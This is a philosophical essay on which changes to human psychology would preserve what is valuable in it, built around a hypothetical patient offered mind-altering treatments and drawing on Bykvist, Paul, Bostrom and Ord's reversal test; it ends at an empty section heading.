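# Which changes to human psychology would preserve what is valuable in it?

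## What does it mean for a mind to be more or less humanlike?

Human psychology is the set of motives, emotions, senses and habits of reasoning that nearly all people share. People value some parts of it, such as love and curiosity, and would gladly lose others, such as dread. Drugs, surgery and illness already change parts of it, and philosophers ask what would happen if people could change any part at will. A modification here means a lasting change to how a mind works. The subject overlaps with the debate on human enhancement (using medicine or technology to raise capacities above the healthy norm), but it is broader because many of the changes people are tempted to make would remove something.

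Suppose a clinic offers a woman, Anna, four modifications, one a year. The first removes her fear of death and the second her sexual desire. The third removes her cognitive biases, the systematic ways human judgement departs from some norm of good reasoning, such as noticing mainly the evidence that supports what one already believes. The fourth gives her a new sense, such as the ability to feel magnetic fields. She can give a sensible reason for accepting each: calmer nights, fewer distractions, fewer mistakes, and more of the world to perceive. Is each modification, taken alone, a gain? And what is left of her at the end? Anna might have a good reason for every modification and still become someone she would never have agreed to become when she first visited the clinic.

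People often think she gets less human each time. That may be true, but it presupposes some way of measuring how human a mind is.

### The space of possible minds

The usual starting point is "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds", a 1984 paper by the British philosopher Aaron Sloman. Shanahan's *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018) explains the space as including the minds that have arisen on Earth, those that could have evolved here or elsewhere, and every artificial mind that someone might build. Sloman cared mostly about the structure of this space. According to Yampolskiy's *The Universe of Minds* (2014), he thought it had many discontinuities, so he rejected both a smooth continuum and a single dividing line between minds and mindless things.

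The best-known map comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. All humans together make up a tiny dot, as Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, draws it. Around the dot lies an ellipse of "transhuman" minds, which may be far cleverer than humans but are still people in a sense that humans would recognise. A larger "posthuman" region contains everything that a transhuman might grow up into, and beyond it lie minds in general. The nesting bears directly on Anna. On this map a mind can leave the region of recognisable people simply by growing, with no leap anywhere. (The map is a sketch. Yudkowsky gives no argument for where the borders run.)

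He himself drew a warning against generalising about minds. Among minds that can be specified in a trillion bits, there are roughly two to the trillionth power possible designs, and a claim that all minds do X is false if one of them is an exception. So anyone who says that no mind could function without a fear of death is probably describing humans.

The distance between two minds is harder to judge than the drawing suggests. Yudkowsky pointed to ATP synthase, a molecular machine that animals, plants and bacteria all have in essentially the same form, and said that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. Phil Goetz, commenting under the essay, agreed that the space is very large but thought this argument for it was invalid. Every English document contains the word "the", but that does not make *Hamlet* more like a restaurant menu than like a foreign play. Goetz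 seems right, because the distance between two minds depends on which features we choose to compare.

Yampolskiy's proof that there are infinitely many minds also shows that a mind can be different without being alien. The proof starts with a mind whose favourite number is N. Copying that mind and changing its favourite number to N+1 gives a second mind, and repeating this without end gives an infinite series of distinct minds, provided that one differing fact is enough to make two minds distinct. Nobody would think the thousandth mind alien, because how alien a mind is depends on which features have changed, and by how much.

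Ivan Havel, quoted by Yampolskiy, gives the most explicit method for comparing features. He assigns every conceivable ability its own axis. Some axes have a numerical scale, others only an order from weaker to stronger, and others just "yes" and "no". If we extend this from abilities to motives and emotions, Anna's changes are easy to plot. Her magnetic sense moves her from "no" to "yes" on one axis, and her fear of death falls to nothing on another that runs from weaker to stronger. But the method can't give a single number for how humanlike she is now, because there is no natural way to add a change from "no" to "yes" to a decline on a scale that has no units.

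Biologists who study animal consciousness have run into the same difficulty. Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020), in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*, distinguish five dimensions:

- perceptual richness, the fineness of detail in what an animal consciously perceives;
- evaluative richness, which concerns how good or bad its experiences feel;
- integration at a time, the degree to which its experience belongs to one subject;
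- integration across time, the degree to which experience forms a continuous stream;
- self-consciousness.

Birch and his co-authors give each species a profile and deny that any single scale ranks species as more or less conscious. *Experience-Specific Dimensions of Consciousness* goes further and calls the single sliding scale a fallacious method. The dimensions may also vary independently within one species. *Modelling developments in consciousness within a multidimensional framework* gives the example of split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. These patients may differ from other people in how unified their experience is.

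Nobody has settled how many dimensions there are. *All animals are conscious in their own way* compares the five above with Dung and Newen's scheme, which has ten. Studies of how ordinary people perceive minds also differ on the number. The usual account has two axes, agency (the capacity to plan and act) and experience (the capacity to feel), but *Perceived AGI* (2026) lists rival findings of three factors, of more than three, and of one underlying continuum. The finding of one continuum would support a single scale only for people's impressions, since these studies measure how people rate minds, not how minds are built. Philip Ball, in the Next Big Idea Club's *The Book of Minds*, says that the coordinates of the space are not yet known.

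A chart with two axes can still be useful, such as cognitive roboticist Murray Shanahan's plot of human-likeness against capacity for consciousness. Humans rank high on both, while an octopus is much less humanlike but, on good evidence, conscious. The chart can also include what Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, calls conscious exotica, which are conscious beings extremely different from anything in terrestrial biology. His main example, chatbots built on language models, also shows that a mind can be humanlike in some ways and not others. Chatbots talk much as people do but are made nothing like a human or any other animal. Anna would be close to the reverse case, with a human body and a human past but motives her friends might find hard to follow.

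Another definition doesn't require adding up distances. *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023) treats humanlike intelligence as a compact region around the human case, where minds are similar enough for one model, at a suitable level of abstraction, to describe them all. By that test, a mind stops being humanlike when the model that fits humans no longer fits it. Anna would probably pass, even after the fourth visit. But the test is about intelligence, and a mind could perceive, remember and reason as humans do while wanting things that no human wants. For questions of value, it is more useful to call a mind "humanlike" when its motives, emotions, senses and reasoning are close to those of ordinary humans, whatever body it has, and "alien" when they are far from them. Each of Anna's four modifications affects one of these four areas.

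### Removing, weakening, replacing, adding

Modifications also differ in whether they remove, weaken or add a trait. *For fiction*, an online thread for novelists, has useful examples because its participants were trying to invent minds that differ from the human one in a single respect. One suggested creatures with no sense of being the same self from day to day, and another suggested creatures that never grow fond of things through familiarity. Both changes remove a trait. Boredom might be weaker in a species that hunts from ambush, since it has to lie still for hours. Conscious control over one's own reward circuitry would be an addition.

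Replacement is the hardest of the four to define. One participant proposed aliens who want to be angry the way humans want to be happy. Another objected that being wanted is what makes a state happiness, whatever it is called. The reply was that happiness also comes with dispositions, such as being more likely to give to charity. Replacing one emotion with another therefore also changes the behaviour that goes with it.

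Whether a change counts as a removal, a weakening or an addition depends partly on how it is described. Removing a bias in judging risks, for example, can also be described as adding a better feel for probability. The distinction is still useful because each kind of change raises different concerns. If a trait is removed, we have to find out what else depended on it, and if it is weakened, the difficulty is usually in deciding how much of it is best. Adding a sense or desire takes nothing away, but the new one may compete with the old ones for attention.

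One participant doubted that very strange minds would appear. He speculated that the pressures of social life would push any intelligent species towards boredom and emotions much like human ones, and that humans already vary about as much as evolved minds can. If he is right, this explains why human traits fit together so well. But it doesn't protect Anna, because a clinic can build a combination of traits that natural selection would have eliminated.

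### Good for whom, and on what theory?

Calling a modification a gain requires a set of values by which to judge the changed mind or life. The most obvious standard is well-being, or how good a life is for the one who lives it. Philosophers commonly sort theories of well-being into three families, a division Derek Parfit popularized in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In the first, a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasant experiences and few unpleasant ones. In the second, it goes well to the extent that the person's desires are satisfied. In the third, some things, usually including friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

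The three theories can disagree about a single change. Suppose that Anna's father has just died and that she could have a treatment that removes her capacity for grief. If pleasure is what matters, the treatment is good for her, so long as her warmer feelings survive it. On the desire theory, the change is bad by her present desires, because she wants to mourn her father and does not want to be a person who shrugs at his death. Afterwards she may have no such desires left to frustrate, and then the change looks harmless. On the third theory, the treatment damages one of the goods on the list if grieving is part of loving someone who has died, but not if grief is only a painful after-effect of love.

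Other changes cause no such disagreement. If Anna is cured of a terror of lifts, she has fewer panics and gets something she wanted, and she loses no friendship or knowledge. Such a change is a *Pareto improvement* (after the economist Vilfredo Pareto), meaning that it is better by at least one of the standards consulted and worse by none. The term also applies to changes that make at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Whether a change qualifies depends on which standards are consulted. If we add the standard of a tradition that honours mastering fear by effort, for example, Anna's cure may no longer qualify. Whether a long series of Pareto improvements must end well is a separate question that needs a proof.

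A broader standard is to judge something *by human lights*, which means by the values that present humans hold, or would hold after careful reflection. The reference to reflection allows that humans may be mistaken about what they value, but it also makes the standard harder to apply, because nobody has finished reflecting.

People who ask whether a modification is a good idea are asking about more than well-being. A man who loses all capacity for guilt may enjoy life more and still make the world worse. A woman who becomes more sensitive to strangers' pain might help them tirelessly but sleep badly. The value of a modification therefore depends on two separate questions: whether it is good for the person, and whether the resulting mind is worth having in the world. The answer to the second may have to allow for kinds of worth that humans are badly placed to see. Whether a modification is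 permissible is a third question, which depends largely on consent and authority and has little to do with which parts of human psychology are valuable. For example, it may be wrong to force a beneficial change on Anna, and she may be within her rights to choose one that won't benefit her.

### Nineteen parts out of twenty

One way to answer the second question is by counting. Participants in an online discussion of population ethics (the part of ethics that deals with which people, and how many, should exist) considered a morality with 20 distinct components. They asked whether a being with 19 of them is worth 95 per cent of a fully moral being, and what a being with only five is worth. One participant replied that a partly moral being may be partly worth creating if all the components are equally valuable and the whole is worth no more than the sum of its parts, but added that both assumptions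 are probably false.

One way to measure a being's worth is to list twenty components of human psychology, give them weights that sum to 1, and add up the weights of the components the being has. With equal weights of 1/20, a being with nineteen components scores 0.95 and one with five scores 0.25. There are 15,504 ways to choose five components from twenty, and equal weights give all of those beings the same worth, whether they kept kindness and honesty or punctuality and good manners. Few people would accept that. Unequal weights fix this problem. If concern for others carried half the total weight, a being that lacked only that would score 0.5 instead of 0.95.

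The bigger assumption behind a weighted sum is independence, meaning that each component adds the same amount whatever else is present. Courage, patience and loyalty don't work that way. They are virtues in someone who cares about other people, but they make someone who enjoys cruelty more dangerous, so a being with 19 components could be worse than one with five. No choice of weights can fix this. At the extreme, worth might work like a product, where a single zero makes the whole zero. Without independence, we can't value each component separately and would have to judge combinations instead. Twenty components that are each present or absent have 1,048,576 combinations.

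The number of components is also unsettled, much like the number of dimensions of consciousness. If we split honesty into not lying and not misleading, a being that lacks both goes from having 19 of 20 components (95 per cent) to 19 of 21 (about 90 per cent), though the being hasn't changed.

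## By whose standard is a changed mind better or worse?

Anna has sung in a choir since she was nine, and music is one of the last things she would give up. Suppose the clinic also sells a pill that would make her permanently indifferent to music and fond of counting instead. She would be as absorbed in counting railings, stairs and swimming pool tiles as she now is in a Bach motet. Nothing else about her would change.

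Anna finds the pill horrible today, but a month after taking it she would be content and a little puzzled by her earlier horror. The pill alters both a trait and the values by which she would judge the alteration. Most treatments leave those values unchanged, so a patient who has a tooth out can judge the result by what she wanted beforehand. Ordinary life also alters people's traits and values, but more slowly. Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, held that whether a man was prudent depends on his own concept of the good, but noted that his values change all through his life, so it isn't clear which concept that is.

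Anna could judge the pill by the values she holds before taking it, by those she would hold afterwards, by only the points on which the two agree, or by a standard independent of both.

### The values held before

The pill is a loss by the values Anna holds now (the *original standard*). This standard is attractive partly because nobody can turn a loss into a gain by changing her values. It also fits how people think about their ideals. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist (2007) gives the example of wanting to be honest and healthy in later life, even if he has by then become dishonest and lazy and no longer cares.

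Some wants, though, are conditional. Someone who looks forward to ice cream tomorrow wants it only if she will still like it then. So the original standard gives a firm answer about the pill only once Anna knows which kind of want she has. A pill that ends her want for concerts takes away little that she cares about now if she wants them the way people want ice cream, but a great deal if she thinks a life without music misses something important.

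The usual objection to judging a change by a person's original values is that this standard forbids growing up. To a seven-year-old girl, adulthood looks like a decline. Adults sit and talk for hours and never want to climb anything, and she can't see what they get in exchange. Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, observes that children find it hard to understand romantic love or why adults make such a fuss about it. If the values someone holds first had authority over everything later, a seven-year-old could be right to refuse puberty, which hardly anyone believes.

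A defender might reply that the girl's present values include a wish to grow up. Many children have that wish, but a child's preference for staying seven forever wouldn't make adulthood bad for her. The defender could also limit the rule to adults, but would then have to explain why Anna's values at thirty have an authority that her values at seven lacked. The natural explanation is that she has seen more and judges better now, which appeals to the quality of her values, not to her having held them first.

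It also seems odd to judge a life by values the person no longer holds. Suppose Anna took the pill by accident ten years ago and has counted happily ever since. It seems wrong to tell her that her life is going badly because of what she used to want. Bykvist makes this objection to any theory that judges all of a person's possible lives by one fixed set of preferences. People were drawn to preference-based theories of well-being because they adjust to changes in personality, and one with fixed preferences doesn't.

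### The values held after

The pill is a gain by the values Anna would hold after taking it. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks and lawns, and accepted that a life arranged around counting would be good for him. Many people will reluctantly agree about a man who was always like that, but they find it harder to say the same of Anna, because her contentment would come from a pill.

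Philosophers call preferences *adaptive* when people form them by adjusting, usually without noticing, to what they can get. The standard example, used in Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), is Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. His loss of interest in the grapes doesn't show that they are. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), applied the idea to women in India who had lived with violence or malnutrition and did not think that anyone had wronged them. If satisfaction afterwards settled whether a change had made someone better off, the easiest way to improve a wretched life would be to lower the person's expectations.

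But adaptation can't be bad in itself. Nussbaum points out that children who want to fly like birds give up the wish and are probably better for it. Elster distinguishes the fox from someone who sees what he can't have and deliberately trains himself to want less, as the Stoics recommended. Anna would be more like the Stoic. Nothing keeps her from music, and she would take the pill knowing what it would do. If the pill is still a mistake, how she acquired her new taste can't be the whole reason. We would also have to look at what she came to like and what she stopped liking.

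If the pill had only one ingredient, which made its taker glad to have taken it, every customer would recommend it. The manufacturer could add the same ingredient to anything, even a pill that causes lifelong migraine. If the gladness were strong enough, each product would be a success by the values its takers held afterwards. Testimony from satisfied users therefore can't show whether a product is good, even though it is sincere.

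"Judge by the values held after" is also less definite than it sounds, because Anna's later values depend on what she does. Bykvist describes a philosopher who must choose between a post in Oxford and life as a folk fiddler in Sweden. He will come to prefer whichever life he picks, so either choice would be the better one by his later values. A bachelor has the opposite problem, since he will wish he were single if he marries and married if he doesn't. Neither man can use this standard to decide, because he would have to know his decision first.

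### Where both agree

A more cautious rule counts a change as a gain only if Anna favours it both before and after. That makes it a Pareto improvement with two standards consulted. Her cure from the terror of lifts passes easily. The counting pill doesn't, and Bykvist's way of setting out such cases shows why. He draws a grid in which each row belongs to a version of the person and each column to a life she might lead. Positive numbers stand for liking that life as a whole, negative ones for disliking it, and zero for indifference. With invented numbers for Anna:

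| | Life with music | Life with counting |
|---|---|---|
| Anna without the pill | 10 | −5 |
| Anna with the pill | 0 | 12 |

The rows disagree, so the rule is silent. It would be silent about a good deal of growing up as well.

Bykvist thinks the rule can fail even when the rows agree. He calls the principle for such cases Dominance. On this principle, if a person would prefer the first life to the second whichever of them she led, the first is better for her. Suppose Anna is in low spirits, and a different version of the pill also makes her more cheerful about everything. Without it, she rates her musical life at 0 and the counting life at −2. With it, she rates the musical life at 8, for the sake of her friends in the choir, and the counting life at 6. She prefers the musical life either way. But she would be indifferent to the musical life while living it, and would like the counting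 life while living that one. If a life is good for someone just when she favours it as she lives it, the counting life is good for her and the musical life isn't. So the musical life can't be the better of the two, although Dominance implies that it is.

Dominance can also lead in a circle. Add gardening as a third possible life, and let the three possible Annas rank them as follows:

- Musical Anna prefers gardening to music and music to counting.
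- Counting Anna prefers music to counting and counting to gardening.
- Gardening Anna prefers counting to gardening and gardening to music.

Each ranking is consistent. But the musical and counting Annas agree that music is better than counting, the counting and gardening Annas agree that counting is better than gardening, and the gardening and musical Annas agree that gardening is better than music. So a series of changes to a mind can end where it began, with no overall improvement, even if the person approves of each change both before and after it.

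Bykvist's own solution is to read the grid along its diagonal, counting each version of Anna's rating only of the life she would actually lead. We compare the 10 that she gives her musical life while living it with the 12 that she would give the counting life while living that, so taking the pill comes out better by two. *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006), his earlier paper on the same problem, argues that how someone would have felt about a life she never led is irrelevant. The diagonal avoids the contradiction and the circle, and its result doesn't depend on what Anna goes on to do. But it requires us to compare how strongly two versions of one person like their lives. Bykvist replies that people make such comparisons all the time, for instance when they say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath.

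Few people will be happy with the result, because enough gladness from the pill would turn the 12 into a 50. Bykvist has some protection against this, since he counts only preferences that are rational, autonomous and authentic, and assumes that the lives he compares are equally desirable in themselves. Much of that protection depends on how these conditions are applied. Anna's love of music also had a cause, probably a patient choirmistress, so we need a standard that isn't simply one of her two sets of values to explain why that love is authentic when her love of counting wouldn't be.

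Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, instead tries to combine the values of a person's past, present and future selves, rather as one might combine the values of a group's members. A simple version for Anna gives a weight *w* to her old values and 1 − *w* to her new ones. If she refuses the pill, her values stay the same and the musical life scores 10. If she takes it, the counting life scores −5*w* + 12(1 − *w*), or 12 − 17*w*, which exceeds 10 only if *w* is below 2/17, about 12 per cent. If *w* is the share of life already lived, Anna at thirty with fifty years to go has a *w* of 37.5 per cent and should refuse, while a child of seven with the same numbers in her grid and seventy-three years to go has a *w* of about 9 per cent and should accept. This allows children to change more freely than adults, which seems right, but it would also allow someone to give a child the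 counting pill.

### A standard independent of both

An independent standard could approve of growing up and reject the migraine pill, whatever its users say. Nussbaum wants one for this reason. She judges lives by a list of central human capabilities, which are things people should be able to do and be. One item covers imagination and thought, including making and enjoying music. Because the list concerns what people *can* do, a woman who could enjoy music but prefers to stay at home loses nothing by it. Anna's pill is an awkward case because she could still attend a concert and hear every note, but something in her that used to respond would be gone. That looks more like losing an ability than changing a habit.

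A hedonist also has an independent standard. He judges lives by their pleasure, and would tell Anna to take the pill if counting gave her more of it. So using a standard independent of Anna's values doesn't end the disagreement. Anyone who uses one has to defend it and be willing to tell some contented people that their lives are worse than they think.

Another approach is to derive an independent standard from what Anna would want if she knew all the facts and made no mistakes in reasoning. Bykvist doubts that this gives a single answer. Without the pill, Anna can know that she would be happy counting and still be appalled, while with the pill she can know that Bach once moved her to tears and not care, and neither reaction involves an error. Defining ideal preferences as preferences for whatever is really desirable would remove the disagreement, but then, he says, the preferences are redundant,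 because what is good for Anna is just whatever is desirable in her life.

### When nobody can know beforehand

So far Anna has had a fair idea of what she would be choosing, because she has been fond of things all her life and can imagine being fond of counting. Some modifications would leave a person in a state she can't imagine beforehand. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines a single chance to become a vampire. One painless bite brings immortality, great strength and new senses, in return for a life without sunlight and a diet of blood from cows and chickens. All your friends have already done it. They love it and would never go back, but they can't explain to a human what it is like.

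People usually make such decisions by imagining what each life would be like and asking which they would rather have. Paul argues that this is impossible here because nobody can know what it is like to be a vampire without being one, so a human can't compare the value of that experience with that of her present life. The friends' enthusiasm doesn't solve the problem, because they now have vampires' preferences.

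Paul thinks that many real choices have this structure. Trying durian, a pungent fruit, teaches people a taste that no description could have taught them, but otherwise leaves them as they were. Having a first child also changes what they care about, and so may a cochlear implant for someone born deaf. She advises people facing these choices to decide by whether they want to discover who they will become. Bykvist's 2015 review of her book explains that discovery is meant to be valuable whether the experience turns out good or bad. That makes it a poor guide for Anna, who would discover something by taking either the counting pill or a pill that made her cruel. *Choosing to be changed*, a reply to Paul, similarly argues that her advice overlooks moral reasons and the part that a person's practical identity should play in a major decision.

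Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, attack an earlier step of the argument. They agree that nobody knows in advance what a truly new experience is like, but deny that this prevents anyone from estimating how good it would be. Most people have never been tortured but can still sensibly estimate how bad it would be. Evidence can come from testimony, other people's behaviour and partly similar experiences. In their example, thousands of people have entered a fairground closet that gives visitors an extremely rare experience, and all say they greatly valued it. A newcomer then has excellent reason to think that she would too. Where reports are mixed, as with durian, she can divide her confidence accordingly. They add that if such estimates were impossible, Paul's argument would rule out rational choice almost everywhere, since nearly any decision could lead to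 a new experience.

This seems to succeed as a reply about ignorance. But as far as we know from the story, visitors to the closet keep their values, while people who become vampires don't. A thousand contented counters would give Anna strong evidence that she would be contented too, but they couldn't tell her whether such contentment is worth the loss of music, because each of them now judges by the new values. Dougherty and his co-authors think the later version of Paul's argument is more successful, but they attribute its force to familiar problems for decision theory, not to the newness of the experience. That diagnosis is right for Anna's pill, since she can picture the counting well enough and still doesn't know which values to judge by.

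### Values that reach further than we can see

The original standard might be less narrow than the objection about growing up assumes. In the earlier essay *Transhumanist Values*, Nick Bostrom borrows a theory from the philosopher David Lewis. On this theory, something is a value for a person if she would want to want it once she was perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. So a person can have values she has never noticed. If a seven-year-old girl would cherish romantic love once she understood it, she already has a reason to grow up. Similarly, ways of living that no human can yet appreciate might be good by the values humans hold now.

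*Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* adds evidence about what people already pursue. Bostrom calls a being *posthuman* if its health, cognition or emotional capacity greatly exceeds anything a human could reach without new technology. People spend heavily on medicine and education, and many work for years at becoming calmer or kinder. He says that those who have the most of a capacity also seem to want more of it, as when gifted musicians put more effort into music than people with no ear for it. It would be surprising if further gains stopped being worthwhile exactly where the human range ends. Bostrom admits that the claim about gifted people rests on anecdote, and that a strong desire for music may be what made them gifted. He doesn't claim to have proved his conclusion.

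People's present values are also hard to determine. In one survey Bostrom cites, respondents were asked how long they would like to live, and only 27 per cent chose 100 years or more. Later in the same survey, 64 per cent said that living to 100 or beyond would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and a life without alcohol. Bostrom concludes that such stated preferences deserve little trust.

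Bostrom's argument works only if becoming acquainted with something informs people without changing what they want. That is plausible for romantic love, although puberty changes a girl's desires as well as her understanding. But nobody can become acquainted with vampirism without becoming a vampire, so it is hard to tell "what you would want if you knew it well" from "what you would want if we changed you". Bostrom's comparison with paraplegia also depends on this distinction. Many able-bodied people say they would rather die than become paraplegic, while most people who have become paraplegic find their lives worth living. Bostrom takes the second group to be the better judges. A critic who worries about adaptive preferences could take the same reports as a sign that people get used to things. Bostrom is surely right about paraplegia, but partly because work, friendship and music remain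 available and people valued them before the injury, whereas the counting pill leaves Anna with nothing that she valued both before and after taking it.

His argument also doesn't support the pill. He thinks the case that a change preserves a person's identity is strongest when the change adds capacities gradually and sacrifices none. His imagined posthuman still listens to music, and it is far better than Mozart's. A pill that added a love of counting without removing the love of motets would fit his argument much better.

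### Goods for humans only

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues that having more of a capacity is not necessarily better for the person who gets it. In *Humanity's End* (2010) he defends what he calls species-relativism, the view that experiences members of one species rightly value may have no value for members of another. In *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) he turns this view into a way of measuring enhancements. A change is better by an outside measure the more it raises a capacity, but by a human measure modest improvements can be valuable while enormous ones are worth less, or even do harm. For example, spectators can imagine a great marathon runner's effort because it is like their own, only greater, but they can't imagine the effort of a being that covers the distance in a few minutes.

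Suppose the pill also lets Anna factor hundred-digit numbers at a glance. By the outside measure, she has gained far more than she has lost. Agar can still say that she is worse off, because the goods she gave up were good for a creature like her and the new ones are not. He can accept that the new life would be splendid for a being that had always been that way. His standard also works better than the original standard for judging growing up, since childhood and adulthood are both part of a human life.

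He gets this result only if he assumes that Anna's good stays tied to humanity after she changes. If her good follows her new nature, she is a flourishing being of another kind, and we can call the change a loss only by looking back to what she was. He also has to explain why a capacity should be most valuable near the human level, which is the kind of claim that Bostrom and Ord's reversal test challenges.

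Bostrom considers a similar view, that the human good belongs to human ways of life. His imagined opponent says that it would not be good for a clover to become a rhododendron, and asks why it should be good for a human to become posthuman. Bostrom answers that people, unlike plants, have interests that depend on what they care about, or would care about under certain conditions. Many human needs also give no reason to stay human. Anna's need for sleep gives her a reason to sleep tonight, but no reason to refuse a change that would end that need.

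Bostrom allows that some interests work differently. His Mr Bloggs is so devoted to Mrs Bloggs that becoming posthuman against her wishes would be bad for him, however much he gained in other ways. Bostrom treats this as a special case and doubts that human nature gives everyone interests of this kind, whereas Agar's argument requires such interests to be common. Anna can find out whether she has one by imagining that she no longer had the want. Most people wouldn't mind losing the need for sleep, but if Anna would mind no longer caring about music, then by Bostrom's own account she has a reason to refuse the pill, whether or not other people share it.

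## Is reluctance to alter human nature a bias or a reason?

Suppose the clinic develops a milder version of the grief treatment. It leaves Anna's capacity for grief in place, but she would get over each death in two-thirds of the time she now takes. She refuses. The doctor then offers her a treatment that would make her grief last 50 percent longer, and she refuses that too. So Anna seems to think she already grieves for about the right length of time. That would be quite a coincidence, because nobody set the length with her good in mind. She may have a reason that she hasn't put into words, or she may just prefer what she is used to.

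### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, based a general method on this kind of coincidence. The method targets *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are. One of their examples is a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Each group chose among six combinations of reliability and price. Among customers with the reliable supply, 60.2 per cent chose to keep it, and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. In that other group, 58.3 per cent chose to keep their service, and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable one.

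The main example in the paper is a safe, affordable gene therapy that raises intelligence. Many people expect the results to be bad on the whole, because cleverer people might get bored sooner, compete harder or invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord then ask about a therapy that safely lowers intelligence. Most of the same people will think that would be bad too. Anyone who holds both views is committed to saying that present intelligence is at a *local optimum*, meaning that a small change in either direction makes things worse. To pass the test, they must explain why. If they can't, we have grounds to suspect that they favour the present level because it is the present level.

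The reasoning depends on probability. If we plot how good the results are against the level of intelligence, the curve may have several peaks, but nearly every point on it lies on a slope, where either slightly more or slightly less intelligence would give better results. Someone who says that humanity is at a peak may be right, but the claim is surprising and needs support.

Some people who oppose changing a trait in either direction can explain why it should stay as it is. Making everyone four inches taller, for example, would bring no obvious benefit, and doors, cars and clothes are already made to fit people at their present height. Others pass the test because they would welcome the opposite change. Michael Sandel, a philosopher who opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should be open to children they didn't design, seems to believe that parents already control too much.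 The US President's Council on Bioethics did less well. It worried about much longer lives and said it wouldn't favour shorter ones either, but it denied that the present lifespan is ideal and didn't pursue the question.

Bostrom and Ord admit in a footnote that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, since a long stretch of the curve is more likely to contain a peak than a short one. Even if slightly shorter grief would be better for Anna, it doesn't follow that having none would be best. The test also requires a quantity that can go up or down, such as the length of grief, and gaining a magnetic sense has no obvious opposite. Clarke (2016) likewise argues that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord suppose, and that they overlooked one way of answering it.

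For small changes in a trait like grief, though, the challenge is hard to avoid, especially because people differ. Suppose Anna's brother gets over a death in half the time she takes, and he wouldn't change how long he grieves either. Unless the best length varies from person to person, at least one of them is wrong.

### The poisoned water

A critic might say that change itself is disruptive or risky. Bostrom and Ord designed a second version, the double reversal test, to account for this. They imagine that a chemical gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage in everyone. Nobody can remove it, but a safe therapy can permanently raise intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage. Surely people should take it. Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear. If nobody does anything, people will become cleverer than they were before the accident, because the therapy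 is permanent. Bostrom and Ord ask whether the authorities should add more of the chemical to prevent this.

Poisoning the water again seems absurd. But without fresh poison, people end up as they would have if they had taken the therapy when the water was clean. If the result is good in one case, there is strong reason to think it is good in the other.

The story separates two meanings of "the status quo": the present level of a trait, and whatever happens if nobody interferes. Taking the therapy preserves the present level, while leaving the water alone avoids interfering. Anyone who approves of both choices has accepted higher intelligence after allowing for its costs and risks.

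The same story may turn out differently if it is about grief. Suppose a pollutant makes grief last 50% longer, and a permanent treatment cuts it by a third, which exactly restores the usual length. When the pollutant is about to clear, people must decide whether to let grief become a third shorter than it used to be. Many would let it. But taking a drug to get the old length back wouldn't seem absurd in the way that poisoning a reservoir does. A man might take it because he thinks he would be letting his mother down if he felt fine so soon after her funeral.

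So the double test doesn't support altering emotions as easily. It does help with a problem with the counting pill, whose satisfied users judged it by values the pill had given them. The people who decide what to do when the pollutant clears still grieve for the ordinary length of time, so they are judging the change before it can make them content.

### What would justify leaving grief alone?

Bostrom and Ord consider four explanations of why a change in either direction might be bad. They argue that none of them works for intelligence, but at least one could work for an emotion.

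Anna could say that natural selection has already found the best amount of grief. Bostrom and Ord accept this kind of argument for the size of the human heart. To make it work for grief, she would have to show that grief plays the same role now as it did in the Stone Age, with the same trade-offs, and that evolution had enough time to find the best amount. She would also have to show that grief contributes to a good life in the way that it contributed to leaving descendants. This last condition is the hardest to meet, since a capacity for cruelty may have helped people leave descendants too. And if grief is a by-product of attachment, as the psychologist John Archer argued in *The Nature of Grief* (1999), selection may never have tuned its length at all. (Bostrom and Anders Sandberg later turned this line of thought into a test for enhancements in general.)

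In *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, Janhonen defends the bias itself on similar grounds, proposing that our attachment to the familiar probably has some lasting adaptive value. That may well be true, but a habit of distrusting change can be useful on average and still mislead us about a particular change.

The argument from *transition costs* is that the disruption of moving to a better level would outweigh the benefits. Bostrom and Ord reply that schools and tax codes would have to adapt to cleverer people only once, while the benefits would last. This reply assumes that everybody changes. If Anna alone recovers quickly from grief, her relatives may find her cold every time someone in the family dies. She could reasonably refuse the treatment for this reason, but the reason would not apply if the whole family took it together.

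Anyone who appeals to *risk* has to show that the expected losses are greater than the expected gains. Uncertainty alone isn't enough, because the results might also be better than anyone foresees. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe couldn't have foreseen literature or music. They add that greater intelligence would help people notice and deal with other dangers. Shorter grief has no such advantage, so caution about shortening grief is more reasonable than caution about raising intelligence was.

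Anna would still need to name a particular danger. The obvious one is that people who grieve less also love less. *Resilience to Loss and Chronic Grief* (Bonanno, Wortman and colleagues, 2002) followed 205 people from before the death of a husband or wife until 18 months afterwards. The most common pattern was resilience, with little depression at any stage, and the resilient people did not seem to have had colder or more troubled marriages. That counts against the worry, although people who recover quickly by nature may differ from those who do so because of a drug.

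The remaining argument comes from *person-affecting* ethics, the view that what matters is benefiting people who exist now or will exist whatever we decide. If a treatment turned Anna into someone else, Anna would not be better off, however well that person's life went. Bostrom and Ord accept that a radical enhancement might conceivably do this, but they too cite the example of growing up. To use this argument against the milder grief treatment, Anna would have to show that recovering a third sooner would make her a different person, which is hard to believe, though it is easier to believe of a long series of treatments.

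### Keeping what exists

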